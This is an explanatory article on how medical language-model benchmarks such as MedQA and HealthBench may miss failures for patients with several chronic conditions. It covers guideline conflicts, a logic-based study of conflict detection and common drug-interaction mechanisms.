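# Why single-condition medical benchmarks may miss language model failures in patients with several conditions

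## Patients with several conditions, and how medical language models are usually tested

Multimorbidity is the presence of two or more long-term conditions in one person, such as diabetes with depression, or heart failure with arthritis. People with multimorbidity tend to take several medicines at once, and a drug that helps one condition can make another worse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give medical advice to patients and clinicians. Developers judge that advice largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a reference answer or marking scheme, and a rule for turning the marks into a score, so that anyone can compare different models on the same items. In many medical benchmark items, the correct answer depends on only one of the patient's diseases.

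### How many older people have several conditions and take many medicines

Most US adults aged 65 or over have more than one chronic condition. *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage* (Watson, Wiltz and colleagues, 2025) used a national telephone survey and found that 78.8% of this group, about 47 million people, had at least two of twelve conditions in 2023, compared with 27.1% of adults aged 18 to 34. The older group most often reported high blood pressure (61.4%), high cholesterol (55.1%) and arthritis (51.3%).

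Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a condition. Watson and colleagues counted obesity and high cholesterol, while an earlier US survey, from 2018, left both out and found 64% for the same age group. *About half of older adults have two or more chronic conditions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues) pooled 49 studies of 729,043 older people and estimated the worldwide share at 46.0%, with a confidence interval from 38% to 55%. Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain, so 46% is a poor guide to any particular country. The share may also grow. Smith (2025) cites a projection that about two-thirds of people aged 65 and over in the UK will have multiple long-term conditions by 2035.

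Polypharmacy is the regular use of many medicines at once. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki, 2026) cites a literature review that found 138 definitions of polypharmacy and related terms, most commonly "five or more medicines". By that definition, 44.1% of Americans aged 65 or over had polypharmacy in the national survey of 2017–2018. *High Polypharmacy Rates Underscore Pharmaceutical Reliance*, from the analytics firm Trilliant Health, gives a newer American figure of 50.9% for 2024. It also reports polypharmacy in 12.0% of under-18s, which suggests a looser way of counting, perhaps one that includes short courses of treatment.

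Europe looks similar. *Polypharmacy Prevalence Among Older Adults* (Gatt Bonanno, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 40,795 people aged 65 or over in 27 European countries and Israel. Overall, 36.2% took at least five drugs on a typical day (polypharmacy), ranging from 25.0% in Slovenia to 51.8% in Poland. Among those aged 75 to 84, the figure was 41.1%. Interviewers asked people to include supplements and non-prescription drugs, which prescription records miss. After adjustment for other factors, people with two or more chronic conditions had about four times the odds of polypharmacy.

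A long list of medicines can be justified. Pstrągowski and colleagues distinguish appropriate polypharmacy, where the patient's diseases justify each drug, from polypharmacy whose combined harm outweighs its benefit. Counting a patient's drugs isn't enough to tell which kind it is. But the prevalence figures show that anyone who advises older people about medicines will constantly meet patients whose other diseases and drugs affect the advice they need.

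### Examination questions

MedQA is the best-known medical benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 set aside for testing. They randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four options, one of them correct. A program compares the letter the model returns with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of matches. Random guessing would score about 25%.

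Some items test a single fact, while others describe a patient and have as their answer the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test to order. In one item that Jin and colleagues present as typical, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells but the culture is negative, and the correct answer is infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The man also has type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, but neither affects the answer. In their other printed example, a 57-year-old man has the signs of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and his well-controlled high blood pressure does not affect the answer.

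Both are single-condition questions, meaning that the correct answer depends on one disease, whatever else the patient has. They show that a test item can describe a patient with two diseases but test knowledge of only one, though two examples are too few to show how much of MedQA is like this.

In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly. Scores are now so high that Vals AI, a company that runs models on public benchmarks, has stopped running this one on new releases. In the final ranking on its *MedQA* leaderboard, from April 2026, OpenAI's o1 came first with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the top score had not risen in more than a year of newer models. Thirteen models scored above 95%, within 1.3 percentage points of one another, so their order means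 little. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate a good model from a better one. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *MedHELM MedQA* also lists a 1,000-question version as saturated.

Harder examinations exist. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 open medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. That average includes many small models, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2, were about a year old by December 2026, so the best current models may score much higher on MedXpertQA. But MedXpertQA still uses examination-style questions, which Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, criticize for often lacking context that a clinician would need.

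### Conversations graded against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses free-text replies instead of multiple-choice answers. The model under test replies to the last message in a health conversation, and a second model scores the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, largely written by models, and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

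Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, never zero. Positive points reward something the reply should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. Write $w_{ij}$ for the points on criterion $j$ of conversation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score for the conversation is then

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},\, 0)}$$

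or in words, the points the reply collected divided by the most it could have collected. The score for one conversation can fall below zero. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, the overall result is the plain average over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1, so a conversation with three criteria weighs as much as one with thirty.

The grading model checks a reply against one criterion at a time and returns true or false, according to the instructions reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of the mental-health conversations in the set. If a criterion has several parts, the reply has to meet all of them, but it doesn't have to mention every item in a list of examples. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means the reply did the undesirable thing.

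Points on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Suppose a conversation has four positive criteria worth 10, 7, 5 and 3 points, and one criterion worth −8 for recommending a harmful drug. A reply that earns all the positive points but recommends the harmful drug scores (25 − 8)/25, or 68%.

Physicians write the criteria, but most of the content also appears in clinical guidelines, the documents in which medical bodies set out how to treat a disease. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked this for HealthBench Professional, a companion set with 1,135 criteria. After setting aside 150 about matters such as formatting, it traced 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) to a passage in an authoritative guideline. Another 28 contradicted the guideline. A model that reproduces guidelines faithfully should therefore score well, but how well its answers serve a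 patient depends on whether the guidelines fit that patient.

HealthBench Professional is not close to saturation. In the results accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 63.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. These scores are shares of the available points, adjusted for reply length, not the share of patients who would get good advice. The grader changes from one report to the next. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 for the Claude models in this comparison, the original HealthBench used GPT-4.1, and Warner and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 mini. A difference of two or three points between separate reports may therefore come from the grader.

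Independent tests also show much room for improvement, at least on work that goes beyond recalling facts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* in October 2026, at 58, but 40% of the index's weight goes to multi-step office work and the use of software tools. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* is a more specific test, in which models have to piece together answers from long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate, at 43.9%. Long records often belong to people with several conditions, but a model can fail such a task by overlooking a document, so a low pass rate is not evidence that models mishandle interactions.

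### Who asks, and what can go wrong

Warner and colleagues note that clinicians consult models through public chatbots and through tools inside electronic health record systems. Patients also ask the chatbots directly, and the companies plan for this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes good answers as ones that recognise when more context is needed and help people understand when to seek care. It names HealthBench as one of the company's measures of progress.

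A model's performance also depends on what the user types. Nature Asia's *Medicine: LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises a study by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios each and randomly assigned them to use one of three models or their usual resources, such as a search engine. Working alone, the models named the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without them. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were old by 2026, and newer ones may do more to draw out missing facts. But part of the problem was that users often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and someone who asks about a sore knee may not think to mention their heart tablets.

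Sometimes the model does have the facts. For example, a 78-year-old tells a chatbot that they have heart failure and take an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, then asks what to take for a painful arthritic knee. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid tends to collect in the lungs and legs. The ACE inhibitor relaxes the blood vessels, which lightens the heart's work, and the diuretic makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. An anti-inflammatory tablet such as ibuprofen or naproxen is a common answer for the knee alone, but it is dangerous for this patient. These drugs make the body retain salt and water, and they can injure the kidneys when combined with an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic.

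This is an ordinary patient. About half of older Americans report arthritis, and *Challenges and Strategies in Medication Management for Patients With Multiple Comorbidities* lists both osteoarthritis and heart failure among the diseases becoming more common as people live longer. The patient takes two regular medicines, too few to meet the usual definition of polypharmacy. In many countries people can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so the patient may consult only a chatbot before taking it.

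The knee question is an interaction case, meaning a test item whose correct answer changes because two or more conditions or drugs are present together. For a patient without heart failure and its medicines, ibuprofen may be a reasonable suggestion. A model could correctly answer separate exam questions on the standard treatments for arthritis and heart failure, and still recommend the wrong tablet here. Only tests on such patients can show whether that happens often. The questions are whether language models give worse advice when a patient's conditions interact than when each condition stands alone and, if so, whether MedQA, HealthBench and similar tests would show it.

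## How guidelines written for one disease conflict in one patient, and whether models notice

Most clinical guidelines cover a single disease, so a patient with five diseases falls under five guidelines. A clinician who follows all five may prescribe drugs that interact or give contradictory advice. The same problem affects language models, because some medical systems look up guideline passages before they answer and test designers often take their reference answers from guidelines.

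### Why guidelines conflict

Different groups of specialists write the guidelines for different diseases. Canada has no central body for guidelines, so each professional society produces its own. Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, examined 18 Canadian guidelines covering 14 diseases that often occur together, and found at least seven systems for grading evidence. The same evidence may get an A in one guideline and a B in another, so a clinician can't settle a conflict between two recommendations just by following the one with the better grade.

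Guidelines can conflict even when one body publishes them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes national guidelines for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but each guideline has its own committee. In *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026) examined the membership of the committees behind 56 NICE guidelines. Specialists in the guideline's own field made up a median of 40.5% of committee members, compared with 15% for generalists such as family doctors.

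The evidence is also narrow, because guideline writers rely heavily on randomised trials, which often exclude people who are old or have other illnesses. The review *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* raises the same problem. Treadwell (2015), a British family doctor, writes in *Coping with complexity* that trial participants differ greatly from the patients in general practice, where people with multimorbidity account for about eight in ten consultations.

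It is less clear how much this matters for the benefit of a drug. *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Fried, O'Leary and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of whether a second illness changes the effect of treating the first. It found 45 studies, 44 of them on pairs of conditions. Of the 25 that compared a treatment's benefit in people with and without the second illness, 19 found no difference, four found a larger benefit in people with the second illness, and two found a smaller benefit or none.

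A drug that works for one disease usually seems to keep working when the patient has another. But of the 45 studies that Fried and colleagues found, more than half reanalysed trials, whose participants had already met the entry criteria. Only two compared harms, the source of most conflicts between guidelines. In the one study that measured patients' whole burden of illness, tight control of blood sugar was associated with fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, in people with diabetes and a low or moderate burden of other illness, but not in those with a high burden.

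### Five guidelines applied to one woman

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, applied every relevant guideline to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease that obstructs breathing), all of moderate severity. She needed 12 drugs, even though the researchers tried to keep her treatment simple and cheap by choosing generics with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for side effects, and by using one drug for two conditions where possible.

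| Condition | Drugs | Conflicts with her other conditions or drugs |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar and may weaken glyburide |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | Aspirin may weaken lisinopril, and together with naproxen it increases the risk of bleeding |
| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen, omeprazole | Naproxen can raise blood pressure, weaken the diuretic (hydrochlorothiazide) and add to the risk of kidney failure |
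| Osteoporosis | Alendronate, calcium with vitamin D | Alendronate with aspirin can upset the stomach, and calcium may weaken aspirin |
| COPD | Ipratropium and albuterol inhalers | None known |

Her day starts at 7 am with an inhaler, a blood sugar test and a foot check. Once a week she also takes alendronate and has to sit upright for half an hour. She takes eight drugs with breakfast, two at 1 pm, five with dinner and one at 11 pm. With two puffs of albuterol as needed, that makes 19 doses a day, not counting the weekly alendronate. Boyd and colleagues also counted 14 non-drug activities, and put the cost of the drugs at $406 a month for a patient without drug insurance.

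Naproxen, the anti-inflammatory for her joints, causes the most problems. It can raise her blood pressure and weaken one of the drugs she takes to lower it, and it makes aspirin more dangerous. Naproxen is also probably why she needs omeprazole, which protects the stomach and was the most expensive item on the list. Other conflicts are minor. Boyd and colleagues note, for example, that hydrochlorothiazide probably has only a small effect on blood sugar.

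Some of the non-drug advice also conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline cautioned that some patients with advanced nerve damage in the feet should avoid it. If the woman was one of those patients, she couldn't follow both guidelines.

Boyd and colleagues also read guidelines for four other diseases, bringing the total to nine. Seven of the nine guidelines gave advice on treating the main disease alongside one other, but only four discussed older people with several diseases. None considered the total burden of treatment on patients or the family members who help them.

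Boyd and colleagues wrote the paper partly in response to plans to pay US doctors according to how closely they followed such guidelines. They warned that this would reward the wrong care for people with several diseases. A benchmark could do the same if it awards points for agreement with each disease's guideline, because a model could earn most of the points by recommending all 12 drugs.

A study of one invented patient can show that guidelines may conflict, but not how often they do. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) argue in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* that such studies probably overstate the problem, because researchers choose the patient's conditions carefully. Dumbreck's team instead counted interactions across whole guidelines.

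### Interactions across 12 UK guidelines

Dumbreck and colleagues started with the NICE guidelines for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, then added nine for conditions that often accompany these three: atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), osteoarthritis, COPD, high blood pressure, previous heart attack, dementia, rheumatoid arthritis, chronic kidney disease and nerve pain. A family doctor and two pharmacists listed the drugs each guideline recommended starting as long-term treatment, then looked them up in the *British National Formulary*, the standard drug reference for UK clinicians.

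The researchers counted a drug-disease interaction when the formulary advised against the drug for all or most people with the other disease. They counted a drug-drug interaction when the formulary marked it as potentially serious, meaning clinicians should avoid the combination or use it only with caution and monitoring.

| | Type 2 diabetes | Depression | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs recommended | 23 | 13 | 11 |
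| Drug-disease interactions | 32 | 6 | 10 |
| Of these, with chronic kidney disease | 27 | 6 | 10 |
| Drug-disease interactions discussed in the guideline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | 133 | 89 | 111 |
| Drug-drug interactions discussed in the guideline | 2 | 1 | 0 |

About a fifth of the drug-drug interactions involved a first-line drug, meaning one the guideline recommended for all or nearly all patients. In the depression guideline, for instance, 19 of the 89 interactions involved selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the usual first choice of antidepressant. That guideline warned only about bleeding when patients combine an SSRI with aspirin or an anti-inflammatory. The heart failure guideline did not explicitly discuss any of its 111 interactions.

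Chronic kidney disease accounts for 43 of the 48 drug-disease interactions that Dumbreck and colleagues found, partly because they counted warnings to change the dose, as well as warnings to avoid the drug, for kidney disease alone. Without the dose changes, kidney disease still accounts for 21 of the remaining 26. A test of drug-disease interactions that left out patients with kidney disease would miss most of these interactions.

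The drug-drug totals count each potentially serious interaction once, however rare it is. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. Statins, a first-line treatment in diabetes, can cause muscle damage when combined with ciclosporin, a second-line drug for rheumatoid arthritis. But only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those would take ciclosporin. Doctors probably combine SSRIs with the painkiller tramadol far more often, since over 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition. That combination can cause serotonin syndrome, which can kill, but the risk seems to be low and nobody has measured it well. The 133 interactions in the diabetes guideline therefore don't mean that most people with diabetes are in danger.

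In other ways the totals are too low, because Dumbreck and colleagues left out drugs for short-term illness, including antibiotics and short courses of anti-inflammatories. Interactions with these drugs are common and important. The study also used guidelines from 2006 to 2011, some of which NICE has since replaced, so the exact numbers describe older advice.

They illustrate the clinical problem with a 72-year-old man who has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes. He already has heart failure, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease, and takes seven drugs, including the blood thinner warfarin. The diabetes guideline offers several drugs, but his other conditions narrow the choice:

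- Heart failure rules out pioglitazone.
- A sulphonylurea could disturb the effect of warfarin and lower his blood sugar too far. He could take one only with closer blood monitoring or a different blood thinner.
- Metformin depends on his kidneys. Doctors measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which falls as the kidneys fail. They should review the dose of metformin below 45 and avoid the drug below 30. His eGFR is 37.

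He and his doctor choose metformin. The doctor also stops amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that interacts with his statin and may be making his ankles swell. The plan is ordinary, but the doctor has to consider the kidney result, the heart failure and the warfarin together to reach it.

### Audits of newer guidelines

Guideline writers have since got better at mentioning a second disease, but much less so at mentioning a third. Fortin, Contant and colleagues (2011), in *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice*, assessed 16 guidelines with an extended version of Boyd and colleagues' checklist. Fifteen gave specific advice for patients with one additional condition, three did so for two additional conditions, and only the guideline on chronic kidney disease did so for more than two.

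Tseng and colleagues counted individual recommendations, which is a stricter test than checking whether a guideline mentions other diseases anywhere. Of 2,509 recommendations in the Canadian guidelines, 72% mentioned only the disease the guideline was about. The guidelines dated from 2012 to 2018, so newer editions may differ.

Australians with dementia have an average of five other conditions. *A need to integrate pharmacological management for multimorbidity into dementia guidelines* (Nagar, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found seven Australian guidelines on drug treatment in dementia, none of which gave comprehensive guidance on multimorbidity or polypharmacy.

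Pretorius and colleagues conducted the largest and newest audit, reading 56 NICE guidelines published between 2013 and 2024. All but one gave some advice for patients with at least one specific additional condition. Only 11 referred to multiple long-term conditions in general, and none had a section on how to adapt care for patients who have them.

Pretorius and colleagues also checked which combinations of diseases the guidelines covered. Pairing each guideline with each of 77 conditions, excluding pairs that match a disease with itself, gives 4,256 possible combinations. The guidelines mentioned 379 of them, or 9%. Many pairs of diseases need no special treatment, and Pretorius and colleagues don't expect every guideline to cover every pair, so the other 91% are not all missing advice. The guidelines mentioned 30% of the possible pairs within one organ system, but only 7% of the pairs across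 different systems. For heart and circulatory diseases, the figures were 44% and 5%. Specialist committees therefore seem most likely to pass over combinations across systems, such as heart failure with a painful knee.

### Guidance written for several conditions

Medical bodies have known about the problem for years. *Advancing Evidence-Based Clinical Care for Older Adults With Multimorbidity*, a 2012 viewpoint from the American Geriatrics Society, cites Boyd and colleagues and warns that guidelines for single disorders can do complex older patients more harm than good. The society also published guiding principles for these patients' care that year. Dumbreck and colleagues note that the principles make checking for drug-disease and drug-drug interactions a key part of good treatment. NICE issued a guideline on multimorbidity in 2016, and Tseng and colleagues summarise its approach as selecting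 and prioritising care according to what the patient wants.

Advice of this kind could help a clinician ask whether the 79-year-old woman needs all 12 drugs. It helps less with a specific choice, such as which painkiller is safe with her other medicines. Clinicians may also not find it, since only four of the 56 guidelines that Pretorius and colleagues read directed readers to NICE's guideline on multimorbidity.

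There are too many combinations of diseases to write a guideline for each. Pretorius and colleagues began with a list of 60 long-term conditions, which can form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a ten-year report by a multimorbidity group at the Guidelines International Network, describes the difficulty of avoiding getting lost in thousands of combinations while still giving advice that clinicians can use.

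Blozik, van den Bussche and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines*, proposed starting with the most common combinations of conditions. They cite an earlier finding that sets of three drawn from six conditions cover nearly half of older people with multimorbidity. The six are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, chronic low back pain, diabetes, osteoarthritis and chronic heart disease caused by narrowed arteries. Guidelines for these combinations would help many patients, but would only partly cover the woman in Boyd and colleagues' example. The ten most common sets of three include her high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoarthritis, but not her osteoporosis or COPD.

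Some guidelines now cover combinations of diseases. The Canadian project C-CHANGE merges recommendations from separate heart and circulation guidelines, and its 2022 edition arranged 83 recommendations by combination, such as obesity with diabetes and high blood pressure. *Management of brain–heart multimorbidity (2026)*, also from Canada, covers patients with both brain and heart disease. Both projects cover only selected groups of diseases, so most combinations still lack a guideline of their own.

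Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that paper guidelines would never cover more than a minority of interactions. They suggested putting guidelines into electronic medical records, where software could combine the recommendations for all of a patient's conditions. To do that safely, the software would have to detect when two recommendations conflict.

### Guideline conflicts as a logic problem

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, built a system to do this. They treat each recommendation as a rule with two parts, a condition $C$ that describes the patient and an action $A$ that the clinician should take:

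$$R: C \Rightarrow A$$

Two rules can conflict if their actions are incompatible, such as when one recommends a drug and the other forbids it. The type of conflict depends on how the groups of patients the rules apply to overlap.

| Type | How the conditions overlap | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Both rules apply to exactly the same patients | With an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis, continue SGLT2 inhibitors; for the same patients, stop them | 37 |
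| Implication | One group of patients lies entirely inside the other | With an eGFR below 30, metformin is contraindicated; with an eGFR below 45, avoid metformin | 115 |
| Local | The groups overlap, but each also contains patients outside the other | With type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45, SGLT2 inhibitors are recommended; with symptomatic low blood pressure, they are contraindicated | 2,442 |

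A clinician who considers one condition at a time will miss a local conflict. Both rules in the last example can be sensible, and they conflict only in a patient who has diabetes with poor kidney function and also low blood pressure.

The examples come from 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs used for diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Xie and Du chose this class because several specialties write about it and emphasize different risks. Cardiologists focus on low blood pressure as a reason to suspend the drug, while diabetes specialists focus on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

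A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first translates each guideline into rules. It matches diseases, drugs and test results to standard medical codes, turns them into statements that can be true or false of a patient, such as "eGFR is below 45", and combines these into conditions and actions. A solver called Z3, which checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then compares the rules.

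For two conditions $p$ and $q$, the solver in effect checks whether a patient could meet $p$ but not $q$, $q$ but not $p$, or both. In the metformin rules, $p$ is an eGFR below 30 and $q$ is an eGFR below 45. Every patient who meets $p$ also meets $q$, but a patient with an eGFR of 40 meets only $q$, so the $p$ group lies inside the $q$ group. If all three kinds of patient are possible, the conditions overlap only in part, and the conflict is local if the rules' actions are incompatible. Given correct rules, the solver's answer is reliable because it follows logically from them.

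Xie and Du report that 90.6% of the conflicts were local, but this doesn't match their counts. The three types of conflict total 2,594 pairs, and the 2,442 local ones make up 94.1% of them. Including the 73 pairs of redundant rules they found, which give the same advice twice, lowers the share to 91.6%. The discrepancy is small, and the local share is above 90% in every case.

The figure of 2,442 is harder to interpret. It counts pairs of conflicting rules, so a few rules can produce many conflicts. If 40 rules recommend a drug for different patients and 60 rules list reasons not to give it, they could form up to 2,400 conflicting pairs. A clinician might see most of these as ordinary exceptions to a recommendation. The solver also checks only whether a patient with both conditions could exist, not whether there are many such patients. And a "condition" in this sense need not be a long-term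 disease. Low blood pressure, for example, may be temporary or a side effect of treatment. The count supports the claim that most conflicts between rules depend on a combination of facts about the patient, which is weaker than Xie and Du's conclusion that the guidelines are consistent for single diseases but fragile for multimorbidity.

The metformin example is barely a conflict, because both rules discourage metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 25 and differ only in how strongly. Under Xie and Du's formal definitions, it seems to be a "disagreement", a milder category that they combine with conflicts when they label their test pairs.

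Direct contradictions may also be more common elsewhere. Xie and Du cite a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease in which recommendations were consistent in only 44 of 124 topic groups.

### Whether language models find the conflicts

Xie and Du then tested whether language models could find the conflicts without a solver. They assembled 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflicted, 69 were redundant and 60 had no logical relation. They compared their full system with four models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

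They scored each system by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the pairs flagged as conflicts that really are conflicts. Recall is the share of the real conflicts that the system flags. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A system that flags every pair has perfect recall but scores low because its precision is poor. One that flags only a single obvious conflict also scores low, because it misses the rest.

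| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with the solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |

GPT-5's scores imply that it found 18 of the 97 conflicts and raised six false alarms, while the system with the solver found about 87. The models did much better at spotting redundant rules, where DeepSeek alone reached an F1 of 0.616 against 0.729 for the full system. Two rules that give the same advice tend to use similar words, so a model can often recognise them without working out exactly which patients each rule covers.

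In the table, DeepSeek scored 0.148 when it had to make the comparison itself and 0.861 when it only had to translate the text and a solver made the comparison. That is good evidence for splitting up the task, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

One reason is that the test pairs came from the system's own output. Clinical experts checked and corrected the labels, but a conflict that the system had overlooked had little chance of getting into the test. This probably inflates its recall. It may also explain how the system found almost 90% of the conflicts even though 19.9% of its translations were wrong in one expert's separate check of 565 rules. The most common error was losing context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone. Xie and Du corrected such errors by hand before counting the conflicts in the 12 guidelines,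 but used uncorrected rules when comparing the system with the models.

The test also contains few of the conflicts that matter most for multimorbidity. Xie and Du kept every example of the rare types but only some of the common ones, which left 20 local conflicts, 40 implication conflicts or disagreements, and 37 intrinsic ones. Local conflicts make up 94% of the conflicts in the guidelines but only 21% of those in the test. The models did worst on local and implication conflicts, but with only 20 local examples, each pair changes recall for that type by five percentage points. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also depend on how a conflict is defined. A model that classified the two metformin rules as compatible would be marked wrong, though many clinicians would agree with it.

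Xie and Du conclude that translating text into logic is the only reliable way to detect conflicts, but tests of four models from 2025 can't establish that. The best models of December 2026 are much more capable and may find many more of these conflicts unaided or use a solver themselves.

In another experiment, Xie and Du added between one and eight unrelated rules to each pair, to imitate a guideline search that returns more text than the model needs. Every model working alone scored lower as the number of extra rules grew. For these models, at least, retrieving more guideline passages could have made a conflict harder to notice.

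None of these tests asked a model to advise a patient. A model could miss the conflict between two abstract rules but still ask about low blood pressure before suggesting an SGLT2 inhibitor, or it could recognise the conflict and still choose the wrong drug.

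## How combinations of drugs and diseases cause harm

Most harmful interactions occur when one drug changes the effect or blood level of another, a disease makes a drug unsafe, or a drug worsens a disease other than the one it treats.

### Drugs that build up in the body

When someone takes a drug regularly, its blood level rises until the body removes the drug as fast as it comes in. For most drugs, the average level $C$ then depends on two quantities, the amount absorbed per hour ($R$) and the clearance ($CL$), which is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour:

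$$C = \frac{R}{CL}$$

If clearance falls by half, the level doubles, even though the patient takes the same tablets as before.

A second drug can lower clearance by blocking the breakdown of the first. The enzyme CYP3A4, found in the gut wall and liver, breaks down most of each dose of the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and the antibiotic clarithromycin disables this enzyme. If a patient who has taken simvastatin safely for years gets clarithromycin for a chest infection, they absorb more of each simvastatin tablet and clear it more slowly. The level of simvastatin in the blood can rise several times over. High levels can destroy muscle, which releases proteins that injure the kidneys. Doctors usually pause simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends or choose a different antibiotic.

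Drugs that leave the body in urine can build up when the kidneys are failing. Gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, leaves almost entirely through the kidneys, so its clearance falls in proportion to kidney function. At a third of normal function, the usual dose produces about three times the usual level, and the patient may become drowsy or confused, or fall. Diabetes can damage both nerves and kidneys, so people who need gabapentin often clear it poorly. The level takes days to climb, so a patient who feels fine after the first few tablets may not connect later confusion with the drug.

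### Effects that add up

Two drugs can also be dangerous at normal blood levels if both act on the same function of the body.

| Harm | Example | How the effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Warfarin for atrial fibrillation, aspirin after a heart attack | Warfarin reduces the proteins that form clots, and aspirin stops blood platelets sticking together |
| Sedation | Morphine for pain, diazepam for anxiety | Both slow the brain, including the part that controls breathing |
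| High potassium | Ramipril (an ACE inhibitor) and spironolactone, both for heart failure | Both weaken a hormone, aldosterone, that makes the kidneys excrete potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart |
| Disturbed heart rhythm | Citalopram for depression, clarithromycin for an infection | Both delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which can set off a dangerously fast rhythm |

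Doctors use some of these combinations on purpose, so knowing that two drugs interact isn't enough to decide whether a patient should avoid taking both. For example, ramipril and spironolactone each help people with heart failure live longer, so many patients should take both and have regular blood tests for potassium.

### Drugs that worsen another disease, and prescribing cascades

Timolol eye drops lower the pressure inside the eye in people with glaucoma by blocking certain receptors. The same receptors in the lungs help keep the airways open. Some of each drop drains through the tear duct into the nose and enters the bloodstream, which can be enough to cause a severe attack in a person with asthma. This interaction is easy to miss because patients may not think of eye drops when they list their medicines.

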